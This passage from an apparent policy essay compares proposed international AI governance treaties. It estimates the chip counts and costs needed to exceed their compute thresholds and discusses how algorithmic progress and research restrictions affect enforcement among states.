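| Forethought | Founders' votes for suppliers; others must buy in | Profits, access, trade, promises on sovereignty | Loss of AI trade | Suppliers, weak states | Large proud states, China |
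| O'Keefe | None specified | Shared benefits | Joint action against undercutting | States that need chips | Chips from elsewhere |
| Emery‑Xu and colleagues | None | Access to services, compensation | Export controls | Weak states, many hosts | Members who sell or shirk |

The twenty governments that called for control of frontier models in September 2026 asked for an institution they could take part in. Each of these designs would give most of them a small share of the votes or none, and only MacAskill acknowledges this drawback.

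### When fewer chips are enough

Both draft treaties set limits in arithmetic operations, so we can estimate how many states could break them. We can assume that an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second and costs about $31,000, based on the price Scher and colleagues give for sixteen.

| Size of training run | Chips needed to finish in a month | Cost of those chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 operations (monitored in the MIRI draft) | 4 | $120,000 |
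| 10^24 operations (banned in the MIRI draft) | 400 | $12 million |
| 10^27 operations (needs permission in MacAskill's) | 400,000 | $12 billion |

MacAskill's project has to guard against perhaps a dozen governments and some large companies. The MIRI treaty has to guard against nearly all governments and many universities, because almost any government could afford $12 million. The threshold is strict to leave a margin of safety, since nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous. But a lower limit also means that far more states could violate the treaty, including many that would have no influence over its terms, so a coalition that chooses one needs more help from outsiders.

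Better algorithms further reduce the number of chips needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations today would take 10^24 a little over six years from now, and its chips would cost $12 million instead of $12 billion. Some advances come all at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold. MacAskill mentions the more extreme possibility of a 100,000-fold improvement within a year. If that became public, a run of 10^27 operations would need only 10^22, which 16 chips could complete in about a week. Countries that had lost good standing could then build models as good as the old ones despite the loss of chips.

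MacAskill would let his project revise its threshold, but a lower threshold works only if someone can find the smaller clusters. The export controls in O'Keefe's plan and NPT+ would also weaken, because a few hundred chips are easier to divert than hundreds of thousands. In the compliance inequality, both the chance of detection and the loss from being cut off would fall. Benefits would remain an incentive for longer, since a country might still prefer the project's latest model to an older one of its own.

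Scher and colleagues propose to address this problem by restricting the research itself. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could detect violations through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Many of those researchers live in Britain, France, Canada, India and other countries that would start without a seat on the Executive Council, and others could move to these countries. The council would be asking their governments to restrict what their scientists may study and to let foreigners question them about it.
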